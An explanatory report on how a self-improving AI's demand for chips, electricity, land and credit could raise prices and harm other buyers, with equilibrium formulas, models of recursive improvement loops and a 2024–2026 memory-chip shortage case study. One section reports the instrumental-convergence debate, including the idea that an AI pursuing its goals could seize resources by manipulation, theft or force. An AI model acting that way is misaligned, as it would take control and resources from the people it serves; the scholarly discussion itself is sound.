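# Economic disruption from a self-improving AI's demand for resources

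## What a self-improving AI would buy, and how sudden demand moves prices

Self-improvement in artificial intelligence (AI) means AI systems doing the research and building that produce better AI systems, which then do better research. Each round of this feedback loop takes computing work, which requires chips, electricity and buildings from the same factories, power grids and construction crews that serve everybody else. If the loop ran quickly, demand for these things could outgrow their supply for years. The question is how that would affect prices, interest rates and ordinary people's living standards, and whether the harm could be severe or would stay within the few industries that use the same parts.

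AI already does part of the work of improving AI. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 report from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for an AI that designs and develops its own successor without human help, which the company had not achieved. But by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, while people still chose which problems to work on. Some doubt that AI's contribution to its own improvement will ever become self-sustaining. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam calculates from current data that this feedback would need to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Companies are already buying hardware despite this dispute. *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, by Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, attributes the current building boom to a belief,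 common among AI companies, that more data and computing power will keep producing more capable systems. Because companies are buying before those systems exist, their purchases would move prices even if the systems turned out to be disappointing.

### What the loop consumes

Compute is the computing work that chips can do. AI developers use it to train a model, which means adjusting its internal numbers using huge amounts of data, and then to run the model for customers or research. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that the compute used in notable training runs has grown by a factor of about 4.5 a year since 2010, and that compute for running models grows by a factor of very roughly 2.5 a year. Satariano and colleagues, using figures from the research firm Epoch AI, report about 20 million chips in AI data centres worldwide in 2026. That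 total is expected to double roughly every nine months and reach about 200 million by the end of 2028.

Chips need a good deal around them before they do anything useful.

| Input | What AI developers need it for | Who else needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Processor chips | The arithmetic of training and running models | Makers of computers, phones, cars and games consoles |
| Memory chips | Holding data close to the processor, which otherwise sits idle | Makers of phones, laptops and ordinary servers |
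| Electricity | Power and cooling | Households, factories, shops |
| Buildings and land | Data centres, chip factories, power plants | Housebuilders, warehouse operators, farmers |
| Metals | Copper wiring, transformers, steel frames | Grid companies, carmakers, builders |
| Skilled labour | Chip engineers, electricians, construction crews | Any firm that builds or repairs things |
| Borrowed money | Paying for all of the above before any revenue arrives | Home buyers, governments, other businesses |

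The column of rival buyers matters as much as the list of inputs, because a shortage of something only AI developers use does little harm outside the AI industry. The inputs also work only in combination, so a shortage of one holds back purchases of the others. A data center full of processors, for example, earns nothing without a grid connection. Prices rise most for whichever input is hardest to expand. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect electricity to be among the earliest limits. They think the largest training runs could grow about another 10,000-fold before power and other constraints stop them, and that chip production might be a later limit. Anthropic also names chip fabrication and grid expansion as possible constraints. Self-improvement may not need much new hardware, however, because better algorithms get more capability out of the same chips.

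### Who does the buying

For now, companies buy on an AI's behalf. A data-centre operator such as Amazon signs the contracts, and shareholders and lenders supply the money, which either group can refuse to do. According to Satariano and colleagues, economists and investors already worry that technology firms are spending faster than AI can pay them back. Full self-improvement might weaken that restraint. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes an Anthropic scenario in which AI does all the work of improving itself and only compute limits the pace. A developer in that position would pay a very high price for another chip, since nothing else would speed up the work.

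In other scenarios the AI system itself is the buyer, with accounts to spend from and goals of its own. The standard argument that such a system would seek a lot of resources comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2008) uses "drives" for tendencies that a sufficiently advanced AI will show unless its designers explicitly counteract them. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro 2013) gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to win games of chess. More computing power improves its play, and more money buys chess books and tutors, so a robot that reasons well about how to reach its goal will try to get both, even though its designers mentioned neither. It also has reason to hurry, because resources that arrive sooner are useful for longer and somebody else might get them first.

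*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) generalized the point as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that certain intermediate aims raise the chance of achieving such a wide range of final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Acquiring resources is one of these aims. Even an agent whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips could use spare resources to keep checking the count, as long as doing so had no relevant cost. That condition fails in a market, because resources have a price. Bostrom acknowledges that agents without a cheap way to get resources, or with competitors of similar power, may often find that acquiring more is not worth the expense.

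Critics reply that an agent won't necessarily pursue everything that would be useful to it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims that defenders tend to treat as one: that resources or power would help with most goals, that agents will therefore pursue them, and that agents will pursue them to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would serve many of Thorstad's own goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even if sure of getting away with it, because Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare and the rule of law. Gallow makes a similar point about honestly earned wealth in *Instrumental Divergence*. Gallow might benefit from being a billionaire but is unlikely to try to become one, because the time it would take is worth more to Gallow than the money.

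Gallow also tested the thesis formally by drawing an agent's desires at random and working out which choices those desires would make rational. They tend to favour acts that leave less to chance, that preserve the agent's present desires, or that keep more choices open later. Gallow found no general tendency to favour acquiring resources. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, supports part of the original idea. In Tarsney's model, power is useful for most goals, but without knowing an agent's goals one often cannot say which of its options brings more power, so the thesis may predict rather little. It predicts more about an agent with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

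These objections count against the claim that AI systems in general will hoard resources. They apply less to self-improvement, because a system with the task of building better AI needs compute for the task itself, so the argument doesn't depend on a claim about arbitrary goals. Thorstad's question of how much a system would acquire remains, and prices depend on the answer. Buying 5% more electricity and buying every megawatt on offer are both ways of acquiring resources, but they would affect prices very differently.

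An AI could also acquire resources without buying them. Omohundro's list of methods includes trade, manipulation, theft and murder. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) model the choice between trading and seizing in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. Their agent acts in a world of separate regions, where resources from one region expand what it can do in the others. It trades and cooperates only while that gains it more than seizing the resources would. Payment gives sellers an income and a reason to produce more, which theft does not. The analysis of prices therefore holds only while the AI system, or the company behind it, pays for what it gets.

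### How a jump in demand becomes a price

A price settles where the quantity sellers offer equals the quantity buyers want. If buyers suddenly want more, the price rises until producers supply more or some buyers give up, and usually both happen. How much of each happens depends on the elasticities of supply and demand, which are the percentages by which the quantity supplied rises and the quantity bought falls when the price rises by 1%. At a supply elasticity of 0.1, a 10% price increase raises the quantity supplied by only about 1%.

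Write *s* for the supply elasticity and *d* for the demand elasticity, and suppose that both stay constant. Let P be the new price as a multiple of the old one. Sellers now offer P^s times as much as before. Buyers would want D times as much at the old price, where D is the factor by which total demand has grown, but at the new price they want only D × P^(−d) times as much. The market clears when the two are equal. Multiplying both sides by P^d gives P^(s + d) = D, and so:

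P = D^(1/(s + d))

The price change depends on the sum of the supply and demand elasticities, so relief has the same effect on the price whether it comes from new production or from buyers who go without, though the distinction matters a great deal to those buyers.

In a hypothetical market of 100 units, AI developers buy 20 and then try to double their purchases. At the old price they now want 40 units and everyone else still wants 80, so total demand rises from 100 to 120 (D = 1.2). With a supply elasticity of 0.1 and a demand elasticity of 0.2, the price rises by a factor of 1.2^(1/0.3), or about 84%, while output grows by only 6%. The other buyers get 11% less of the good and pay 63% more in total. With a supply elasticity of 1 and a demand elasticity of 0.5, the same increase in demand raises the price by about 13%.

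| Supply elasticity | Demand elasticity | Rise in price | Rise in output | Fall in other buyers' purchases | Growth in total demand that would double the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 84% | 6% | 11% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 26% | 12% | 7% | 74% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 13% | 13% | 6% | 183% |

The figures hold only if AI developers are as sensitive to price as other buyers. If they are in a race and will buy their full 40 units at any price, the price in the market with elasticities of 0.1 and 0.2 rises to about 2.2 times its old level, and the other buyers get 15% less than before. The effect also depends on the AI industry's share of the market. An industry that buys 1% of a market's output can double its purchases and hardly move the price, so the same surge might double the price of memory chips but barely affect the price of steel.

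Supply elasticity is low at first and grows with time. In the first weeks after a surge, producers can do little more than sell from stock and run their existing plants harder. Over some months they can add shifts or convert production lines from other goods. Output expands substantially only after the supply lead time, which is how long new capacity such as a chip factory, mine or power plant takes to start producing. Demand elasticity also tends to be lowest at the start, because a factory built around one material cannot quickly switch to another. One market can therefore move down the rows of the table over the years, with a price spike that fades as new plants open.

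Chip supply was easier to expand at first than this suggests. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), an essay in the newsletter Second Thoughts, points out that before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and that chip factories switch readily between designs. The world's AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the beginning of 2022, partly because manufacturers could shift production in this way. But switching takes capacity from other chip buyers, and it ends when little capacity is left to switch.

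After that, the outcome depends on how fast demand grows relative to the lead time. Suppose purchases double every nine months, in line with Epoch AI's projection for chips, and a new plant takes three years. Demand from AI developers doubles four times before the plant opens, rising from 20 units to 320, and D is 4. With elasticities still at 0.1 and 0.2, the formula gives a price about a hundred times the old level. That figure isn't credible, because constant elasticities are a fair approximation only for modest changes, not for a fourfold jump. Long before the price rose that far, other users would have shut down, found substitutes or persuaded a government to ration, and the AI developers would probably have run out of money.

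Producers' expectations can shorten or lengthen the wait for new supply. A mining company that sees the demand coming can start digging early, but one that suspects a bubble will hold back, with some reason. Satariano and colleagues recall that the railway boom of the 1800s, electrification in the 1920s and the dot-com years all ended in recessions or a crash that ruined companies that had overspent. AI might help to expand supply, though unevenly. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect it to speed up research most where reasoning or simulation is enough, and least where progress needs slow or expensive experiments. By the same logic, it could speed up the design of a power plant far more than the pouring of its foundations. It could do little about land near a given city, because the supply hardly grows when prices rise.

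### From a dear input to hardship

When only one input becomes more expensive, its relative price (its price measured against the prices of other goods) rises. This hurts the people and firms that use the input, roughly in proportion to the share of their budget they spend on it. If 2% of a household's spending pays for memory chips inside other products, a doubling of memory prices cuts what that household can buy by about 2%, or less if it puts off replacing a laptop. Makers of cheap phones may suffer far more. The extra money goes to whoever makes or owns the scarce good.

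Heavy spending by AI developers can affect people who never buy the same inputs, because it can raise inflation and interest rates. If workers and factories elsewhere are already busy, total spending exceeds what the economy can produce, and prices rise across the economy rather than only for those inputs. Central banks usually respond by raising interest rates. The developers' own borrowing also raises rates, because it competes for savings with mortgages and ordinary business loans. Economists call this crowding out: one buyer's or borrower's spending displaces that of others through higher prices or interest rates. For example, a family might be unable to buy a house because spending on data centres has raised mortgage rates.

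The most serious possibility is that machines outbid people for necessities over the long term. In the two previous cases time helps, as new plants open and inflation subsides, but it helps less where supply can hardly grow. If a hectare earns more under solar panels for a data centre than under wheat, farmers must match that rent or give up the land, and food costs more for as long as the difference lasts. Who is worse off then depends on ownership, because people who own the land or shares in the machines gain income as prices rise, while people who live on wages may not.

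This report uses two definitions to compare different episodes. Single-market disruption means that the price of one input at least doubles and its other users must cut back. Severe disruption means an economy-wide fall in what most people can buy, lasting a year or more. Neither is a standard term in economics, and others could reasonably set different thresholds. In the invented market with elasticities of 0.1 and 0.2, the 84% price rise falls short of single-market disruption, but the rise when AI developers refuse to economise meets the definition. Smaller price rises can cause severe disruption. If food, energy and rent take 60% of a typical household's budget and their prices rise 10% relative to its income, the household can afford about 6% less. A year of that across most of the population would qualify as severe disruption even if total output were growing.

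## How much new hardware self-improvement would need

An AI that improved itself only through better software could do so on chips its developer already owns, with little effect on the rest of the economy. If every improvement required new chip factories, power plants and mines, the pressure on other buyers would be far greater. Recent models of the process differ on how far better software alone can take an AI, and how much hardware AI developers would want depends largely on the answer.

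### Better software on the same chips

The models measure progress by algorithmic efficiency, which rises as developers need less compute to reach a given level of AI capability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model, by a factor of 700 in seven years.

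Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out a simple version of the feedback loop. It starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for research in general:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

A is algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is the rate at which it improves. L is the number of researchers, and δ (delta) is how productive each one is. The exponent λ (lambda), which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated effort. At λ = 0.5, four times as many people working at once get only twice as much done. β (beta), which is above 0, accounts for ideas becoming harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

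When AI does all the research, the number of researchers depends on the chips. Doubling the compute C lets a developer run twice as many AI researchers, and so does doubling their efficiency, which gives L = C · A. Putting this into Jones's equation produces Ord's:

dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, δ · C^λ · A^(λ−β). If C is fixed and λ exceeds β, the exponent on A is positive, so the growth rate rises with efficiency and progress accelerates without any new chips. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.3, for example, each doubling of efficiency takes 13% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, efficiency in the model becomes infinite in a little under eight years. With β = 0.7 instead, each doubling takes 15% longer than the one before.

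Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects infinite efficiency in reality, and points out that the equation leaves out the time it takes to design, train and test each new system. If this "generation time" cannot fall below some minimum, efficiency cannot become infinite by any particular date, however large the gain from each round. It could still grow faster than exponentially.

Whether software can accelerate alone therefore depends on whether λ/β is above 1. Researchers can estimate that ratio from past data without knowing either number. In Jones's equation, efficiency A grows at the rate δ · L^λ · A^(−β), where L is research effort. This rate stays steady only if λ times the growth rate of L equals β times the growth rate of A, in which case λ/β is the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of L. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates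 the ratio at 1.07, with a 95% range from 0.45 to 2.52. Earlier estimates that Tadepalli collects include 0.83 for computer chess and 1.89 for language models. The evidence is consistent with both a software loop that sustains itself and one that dies out.

Tadepalli adds the requirement that AI take over a growing share of research tasks fast enough to keep the tasks still done by people from limiting overall progress. When Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random from their plausible ranges, both requirements were met in 49% of the draws. Tadepalli warns against reading that figure as the probability of an acceleration, since the ranges come from noisy historical data.

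More chips would speed up even a software loop that doesn't need them, because the rate of improvement still depends on compute (C). At λ = 0.5, a developer with four times the compute improves its algorithms twice as fast at any given level of efficiency.

### Three loops and what each requires

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the research group Forethought, describes three ways AI could improve itself. In the software loop, AI develops better AI software. In the chip-technology loop, it designs better chips, and in the chip-production loop, AI and robots build more of them. Forethought uses effective compute to measure how much progress is possible, counting both the chips' computing power and the efficiency of the software running on them. Its estimates are very rough, and its odds of acceleration don't account for human obstacles such as regulation.

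| Loop | Main delay in each round | Odds that it accelerates alone | Room to raise effective compute | New physical capacity required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model | About 50% | 10^12 to 10^13 times | None |
| Chip technology | Many months to refit factories and make new chips | About 65% | 10^6 times | Refitted chip factories |
| Chip production | Years to build chip factories | About 80% | 10^5 times with energy captured on Earth | Chip factories, mines and power supply |

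The loop most likely to accelerate would also put by far the most pressure on other industries. Forethought argues that twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so any improvement in their design makes the process accelerate, unless raw materials become much harder to extract. But this loop would probably start last, because chip production requires robots that can handle a huge variety of physical work. Software research happens entirely on computers, and AI companies can observe their own staff doing it.

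How much warning suppliers get depends on the order and timing of these loops. Forethought describes a gradual scenario in which software and chip design can't sustain an acceleration, so the acceleration has to wait for new factories, and progress starts at about its 2020 to 2024 pace. Mines and power companies would then have years of warning. In its rapid scenario, software improves effective compute at least a millionfold over months, before the hardware loops start. Suppliers would have little warning, though the far better AI might also speed up factory construction. In a third scenario, software improves quickly by a factor of about a thousand and then slows down, which would give supply time to catch up.

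Weak loops can also strengthen each other. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model an economy in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive when these effects together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, automating all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors produced infinite growth within six years. Ord's minimum generation time is a reason not to take the infinity literally, but the result matters for hardware because it means that a software loop too weak to accelerate alone could still do so with modest help from other industries.

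### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues test whether the acceleration has already begun. They call it self-sustaining if AI systems are enough to speed up progress in AI capabilities without any growth in outside inputs, such as human labour or training compute. Their condition is that three numbers multiplied together exceed 1:

- the return to research, meaning the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort
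- the response of research effort to AI capability
- the response of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency

They put the return to research at about 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many tests, and estimate the third number at 6.5. The second number must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point on the index has to make AI research about 15% more productive. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 differ by one point.

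The observed return looks smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when measured gains from AI in engineering work were not clearly above zero. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. Over 16 points, that is a gain of about 9% a point, whereas 15% a point would have made them about nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and Anthropic's August 2026 risk report supports them. As Benzinga (2026) describes the report, the company did not believe AI had yet doubled the speed of its research, though it had become less confident of this. A doubling over the same 16 points would be only about 4% a point. A return of 15% a point is between three and four times that, which is not far from Naam's estimate that the feedback must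 become five to ten times stronger.

The gap may not last, because newer models help with research much more than old ones did. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, tracks how much of the company's AI research is done by AI. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of that work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. It did not work fully autonomously in any area the company measured. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* adds that more than 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at the company at any one time. These figures measure how widely Anthropic uses AI, and handing over a quarter of a company's research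 may not speed up the whole much if the remaining work sets the pace.

An acceleration might also stay within AI research. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. The loop can run even if only the narrow kind improves. AI may get very good at tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as making code run faster, but improve much more slowly at messier work that customers would pay for. The gains could also stop abruptly. If a piece of software already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed, AI research can at most double its performance.

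This distinction affects who could pay for more hardware. The paper describes an economic feedback loop in which better AI earns more revenue, which buys more compute, which makes better AI. The loop can operate within a single company without visibly affecting the wider economy. A narrow acceleration would weaken it, because the developer's algorithms would improve rapidly but it would not have much more to sell. Investors might still cover the cost. They currently fund most of AI companies' spending, even though revenue has roughly tripled each year.

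### Whether experiments need ever more compute

The case for modest hardware demand assumes that AI researchers can make progress with the compute they have. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that they probably can, and that the first systems able to fully automate AI development might create dramatically better ones within months on a fixed stock of chips. The objection is that automated researchers, however many there are, can't find out which new training methods work without trying them on real models, which uses chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10%.

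How badly this limits progress depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and experimental compute, which measures how easily one can replace the other. At an elasticity of zero, the two work only in fixed proportions, so extra researchers add nothing without more compute. Suppose the two start out equally important in the formula economists normally use for such cases, and the supply of AI researchers then becomes unlimited while experimental compute stays fixed. Total research effort can only triple if the elasticity is 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses for substitution between research tasks. It can grow about 500-fold at 0.9, and without limit at 1 or above.

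A fairly small difference in one number separates a minor speed-up from an explosion, and nobody has a good estimate of that number. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure it from changes in the relative cost of researchers and compute at AI companies, but Cunningham and colleagues report that their findings were inconclusive. Tadepalli's model leaves out both experimental and training compute, so its borderline result assumes that neither runs short. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* raises a separate concern, that limits on how much work can usefully be done at once could cause delay. In Ord's equation, such limits correspond to a low λ.

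The other half of the dispute is about training compute. Gundlach and co-authors found that past algorithmic improvements helped large training runs much more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme case to show what this could mean. Normally, a model's capability would depend on A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute, so better algorithms could make up for a lack of chips. In the extreme case, capability depends on T multiplied by the smaller of A and T. Once A has caught up with T, better algorithms don't increase capability until the developer gets more chips.

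The paper also suggests a reply, which is that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large training runs because AI companies kept making the runs larger and had little reason to look for any other kind. If compute stopped growing, they would start looking for methods that get more out of small runs. The historical record can't settle this, because the field has hardly ever had to work with a fixed supply of chips. There is some evidence that researchers adapt. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running AI coding tools had grown 100-fold in six months. A company can evidently move chips to automated research very quickly, but those chips are then unavailable for experiments.

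### How rising prices slow the loop

If self-improvement does need more hardware, developers must buy it from suppliers who can't expand overnight. Suppose that one buyer dominates the market for an input such as chips and multiplies its budget by R. Write e for the supply elasticity. If the price rises to P times its old level, sellers supply P^e times as much as before. The buyer's spending is price times quantity, so:

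R = P × P^e = P^(1+e)

The price therefore rises by a factor of R^(1/(1+e)), and the quantity by a factor of R^(e/(1+e)). The table applies this to a tenfold increase in the budget. Its last column uses Ord's equation with λ = 0.5 and assumes the buyer keeps spending at the new rate until its whole stock of chips has grown in proportion.

| Supply elasticity | Price | Quantity bought | Speed of software progress at a given efficiency |
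|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6.8 times | 1.5 times | 1.2 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 2 | 2.2 times | 4.6 times | 2.2 times |
| No price rise at all | Unchanged | 10 times | 3.2 times |

When chip supply is tight, most of the extra money goes to sellers through higher prices, and very little buys more hardware for the self-improvement loop. A dominant buyer also has a reason to stop buying early, because each additional chip raises the price of all the others it buys. At a supply elasticity of 0.2, one more chip effectively costs it six times the market price. A single large developer would take this into account, but several rivals bidding against each other would do so much less, since each bears only part of the price increase it causes.

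Rising chip prices weaken the economic feedback loop. Cunningham and colleagues assume that a company can buy more chips without much effect on their price, so its purchases rise in proportion to revenue. If prices rise with demand, a 1% increase in revenue buys only e/(1+e) percent more chips, where e is the elasticity of supply. Suppose a loop runs only from revenue to chips and back, and each 1% increase in compute eventually pays for another 1.2% at constant prices. That loop accelerates, but with a supply elasticity of 2, the 1.2 falls to 0.8 and the loop dies away. It keeps accelerating only if the elasticity is above 5, which would be high for an industry that needs years to build a factory.

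The calculation is too pessimistic for a buyer that doesn't yet dominate its market, because such a buyer can also take chips from other users. Suppose that AI developers buy 20 of every 100 chips, and that the supply elasticity and the other users' demand elasticity are both 0.2. If the price rises 1%, producers make another 0.2 chips and other users buy 0.16 fewer. The developers can therefore buy 0.36 more chips, or 1.8% more than before, so they face an effective supply elasticity of 1.8. Nearly half of those added chips come from other users. Once the developers buy 90 of every 100 chips, the effective elasticity drops to about 0.24, because other users have few chips left to give up. Rapid growth in AI hardware is therefore easiest early on, when more of the added chips come from other users, and gets harder as those users' share of the market shrinks.

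So far, prices have slowed the loop less than the lowest elasticity in the table would suggest. At an elasticity of 0.2, a buyer who tripled its budget in a year, about the rate at which AI companies' revenue has grown, would get only 20% more chips. Total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year, partly because factories could switch from making other chips and partly because the chips themselves improved. A better design provides more compute without another factory, so the chip-technology loop can offset some of the price increase. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has considered a scenario in which shortages of chips and energy stall AI progress, but thinks it unlikely because no slowdown is visible yet. That is weak evidence that supply could keep up with a much larger surge in demand. More money can't always speed up construction, either. Local opposition led to the cancellation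 of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### Whether efficiency reduces the demand for chips

Better algorithms let a developer do the same work with fewer chips, but they also make AI work cheaper, so people want more of it. The economist William Stanley Jevons made this argument about coal and steam engines in 1865. If the savings reach customers, greater efficiency increases the total number of chips needed only if the price elasticity of demand is above 1. For example, if efficiency triples, the price of AI work falls to a third. With an elasticity of 0.5, customers buy about 1.7 times as much, and the chips needed to serve them fall by 42%. With an elasticity of 1.5, they buy 5.2 times as much, and the chips needed rise by 73%.

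Recent history suggests that a self-improving AI would need more chips. Most published estimates of the growth in algorithmic efficiency are about threefold a year, and one is as high as tenfold, yet AI companies have kept adding hardware at a similar pace. This counts against the idea that efficiency alone will make the demand for hardware go away, though it doesn't prove that efficiency caused the demand to grow. Models also became more capable in those years, and investors were paying for expected profits.

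The effect could be even stronger inside an AI company. In Ord's equation, adding 1% to the stock of chips raises the growth rate of efficiency by λ percent of its current value. If λ is 0.5, that 1% adds half a percentage point when efficiency is growing at 100% a year, and five points when the loop has accelerated to 1,000% a year. Extra chips become more valuable to a developer as its software loop speeds up. Cunningham and colleagues likewise expect a self-sustaining acceleration to raise the return on investment in compute and attract more investment. Demand would grow less if the acceleration stayed narrow and brought in no revenue. The growth in demand might also come later. Forethought expects developers to concentrate on software first and turn to hardware as the easier gains run out.

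A software acceleration that lasted only a few months would end before a new chip factory could open, so developers would have to bid for existing chips. That could make computing power very expensive for other companies that rent it. Developers' demand for metals and land would barely change, since there would be few new chips to house. At a supply elasticity of 0.2, a dominant buyer would have to raise its budget only 2.3-fold to double the price. At an elasticity of 2, it would have to raise its budget eightfold. A doubling of the price is enough for single-market disruption if other users have to cut back. Because most households spend little on chips, severe disruption would probably require the chip-production loop, or a building boom in anticipation of it, to raise the cost of things households can't do without, such as electricity and housing.

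## Memory chips, 2024 to 2026

Memory chips more than doubled in price during 2025 without a self-improving AI, as companies bought them for ordinary AI data centres. By November 2026, some cost ten times as much as a year earlier. Phones, laptops, cars and games consoles need the same chips, which makes this the clearest current case of AI demand making an input scarce for everyone else.

### Why AI and laptops compete for the same factories

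Most devices use two kinds of memory. DRAM (dynamic random-access memory) holds the data the processor is working on and loses it when the power is off. NAND flash stores files permanently in phones, memory cards and the solid-state drives (SSDs) inside laptops. AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is DRAM stacked in layers and mounted beside the processor so that data reaches it faster. The National reports that HBM sales grew from about $4 billion in 2023 to an estimated $77 billion in 2026.

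Samsung and SK hynix in South Korea and Micron in the United States make about 90% of the world's DRAM, according to TechRadar's *The AI infrastructure paradox*. HBM competes for the same production capacity as DDR5, the current standard type of DRAM. Evertiq's *Tight DRAM supply to boost DDR5 Contract prices* (2025) reports that HBM sold for more than four times as much as DDR5 in mid-2025, which gave makers a strong incentive to switch to HBM. The switch also limited total output, because each new generation of HBM needs more silicon wafers for the same amount of memory. The Korea Herald's *Memory supercycle builds as HBM demand lifts Samsung, SK hynix earnings* reports that by December 2025 DRAM makers had only two to three weeks of stock left.

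HBM explains only part of the shortage. Running AI models for customers also takes many ordinary servers, and in late 2025 cloud companies began ordering standard DRAM for those too. TrendForce, the research firm whose figures most accounts of the shortage rely on, expected DDR5 to become more profitable than HBM in early 2026. That gave makers a reason to move some capacity back to DDR5, but for servers rather than laptops. Evertiq's *DRAM and NAND Flash prices to surge in Q1 2026* (2026) reports a TrendForce forecast that laptop SSD prices would rise more than 40% in a single quarter, even though laptop shipments were falling, because makers were shifting NAND capacity to data-centre drives. Clubic's *OpenAI a signé des deals pour 40% de la RAM mondiale* cites a TrendForce estimate that data centres would take 70% of all memory chips made in 2026.

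### Prices from early 2025 to November 2026

Memory makers sell most of their chips under contracts and renegotiate prices every few months. Distributors trade the small remainder on a spot market, where prices react more to sentiment. The table covers three products. Its spot prices come from Kundu's *DDR5 prices drop nearly 30%*, PC Gamer's *Samsung and other memory manufacturers reportedly leave DDR5 buyers hanging* and 이's *DDR5 현물가격 '1% 하락', 또 'AI 고점론'…삼성·SK하이닉스 수요 위축되나*, and its NAND prices from HeadTopics' *AI 수요에도 D램 상승세 둔화, 낸드 23개월 만에 하락 전환*.

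| Date | DDR4 chip, 16 gigabits (older DRAM, spot) | DDR5 chip, 16 gigabits (spot) | NAND chip, 128 gigabits (contract) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | $3.20 | – | $2.20 |
| September 2025 | – | Under $10 | – |
| Spring 2026 | $74.10 | $37.20 | – |
| September 2026 | – | – | $30.60 |
| November 2026 | $81.68 | $60.67 | $28.20 |

Contract prices, which matter more, rose later but also steeply. They rose 45–50% in the last quarter of 2025 and another 93–98% in the first quarter of 2026, and TrendForce forecast a further rise of 58–63% in the second. If that forecast was right, ordinary DRAM cost about 4.6 times as much at the end of those nine months as at the start. The rise then slowed, and in November 2026 the contract price of a common PC memory chip went up by only 1.8%.

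A tenfold rise within a year is therefore the top of the range. Counterpoint Research figures reported by 이 give a fairer average. Worldwide DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369% higher than a year earlier, but shipments were only 4% higher, so the average price was about 4.5 times the old one. If existing factories could raise output by only 4% in response, their supply elasticity was roughly 0.03, well below the lowest value in this report's invented markets. The true elasticity is probably somewhat higher, since the move to HBM reduced how much memory each wafer yields.

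The shortage looks small when measured in chips. Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman meets with Samsung leadership to secure more RAM* cites a TrendForce estimate that DRAM supply would fall 1% to 2% short of demand in 2026. Presumably that is the gap left after high prices had driven many buyers away. Cloud companies stayed because they cared more about supply than price. Evertiq's *Price rally lifts 4Q25 DRAM revenue 29.4% QoQ* (2026) notes that other buyers were likely to match the cloud companies' prices to keep an allocation.

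### What happened to everyone else

Shoppers noticed within weeks. The National checked 18 popular memory and storage products on Amazon's American site and found that all had risen in price, by 85% to 553%. A 32-gigabyte memory kit that cost $52 in June 2025 cost $250 in September 2026. Prices of finished products rose by less because memory is only one of their parts. Hindustan Times' *The Mad Dash For Memory Chips* reports that Apple raised MacBook prices by $100 to $500 and the starting price of its iPhone Pro models by $100. The same Xbox model cost $600, 33% more than a year earlier, and Amazon's Echo Dot speaker cost $80, 60% more.

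Some companies sold less for the money. Motorola's newest Edge phone costs $50 more than its predecessor but has half the storage, a smaller screen and a smaller battery. Framework, a small American computer maker, lost its memory suppliers after customers had placed orders, so it cut the memory in those machines, lowered their prices and wrote to each customer to apologise. Valve postponed its Steam Machine, a gaming computer planned for early 2026. Micron closed Crucial, its consumer memory brand since 1996. UNIAN's *Оперативна пам'ять має бути в дата-центрах, а не в домашніх ПК* reports that Asus and Meizu have announced they are leaving the smartphone market.

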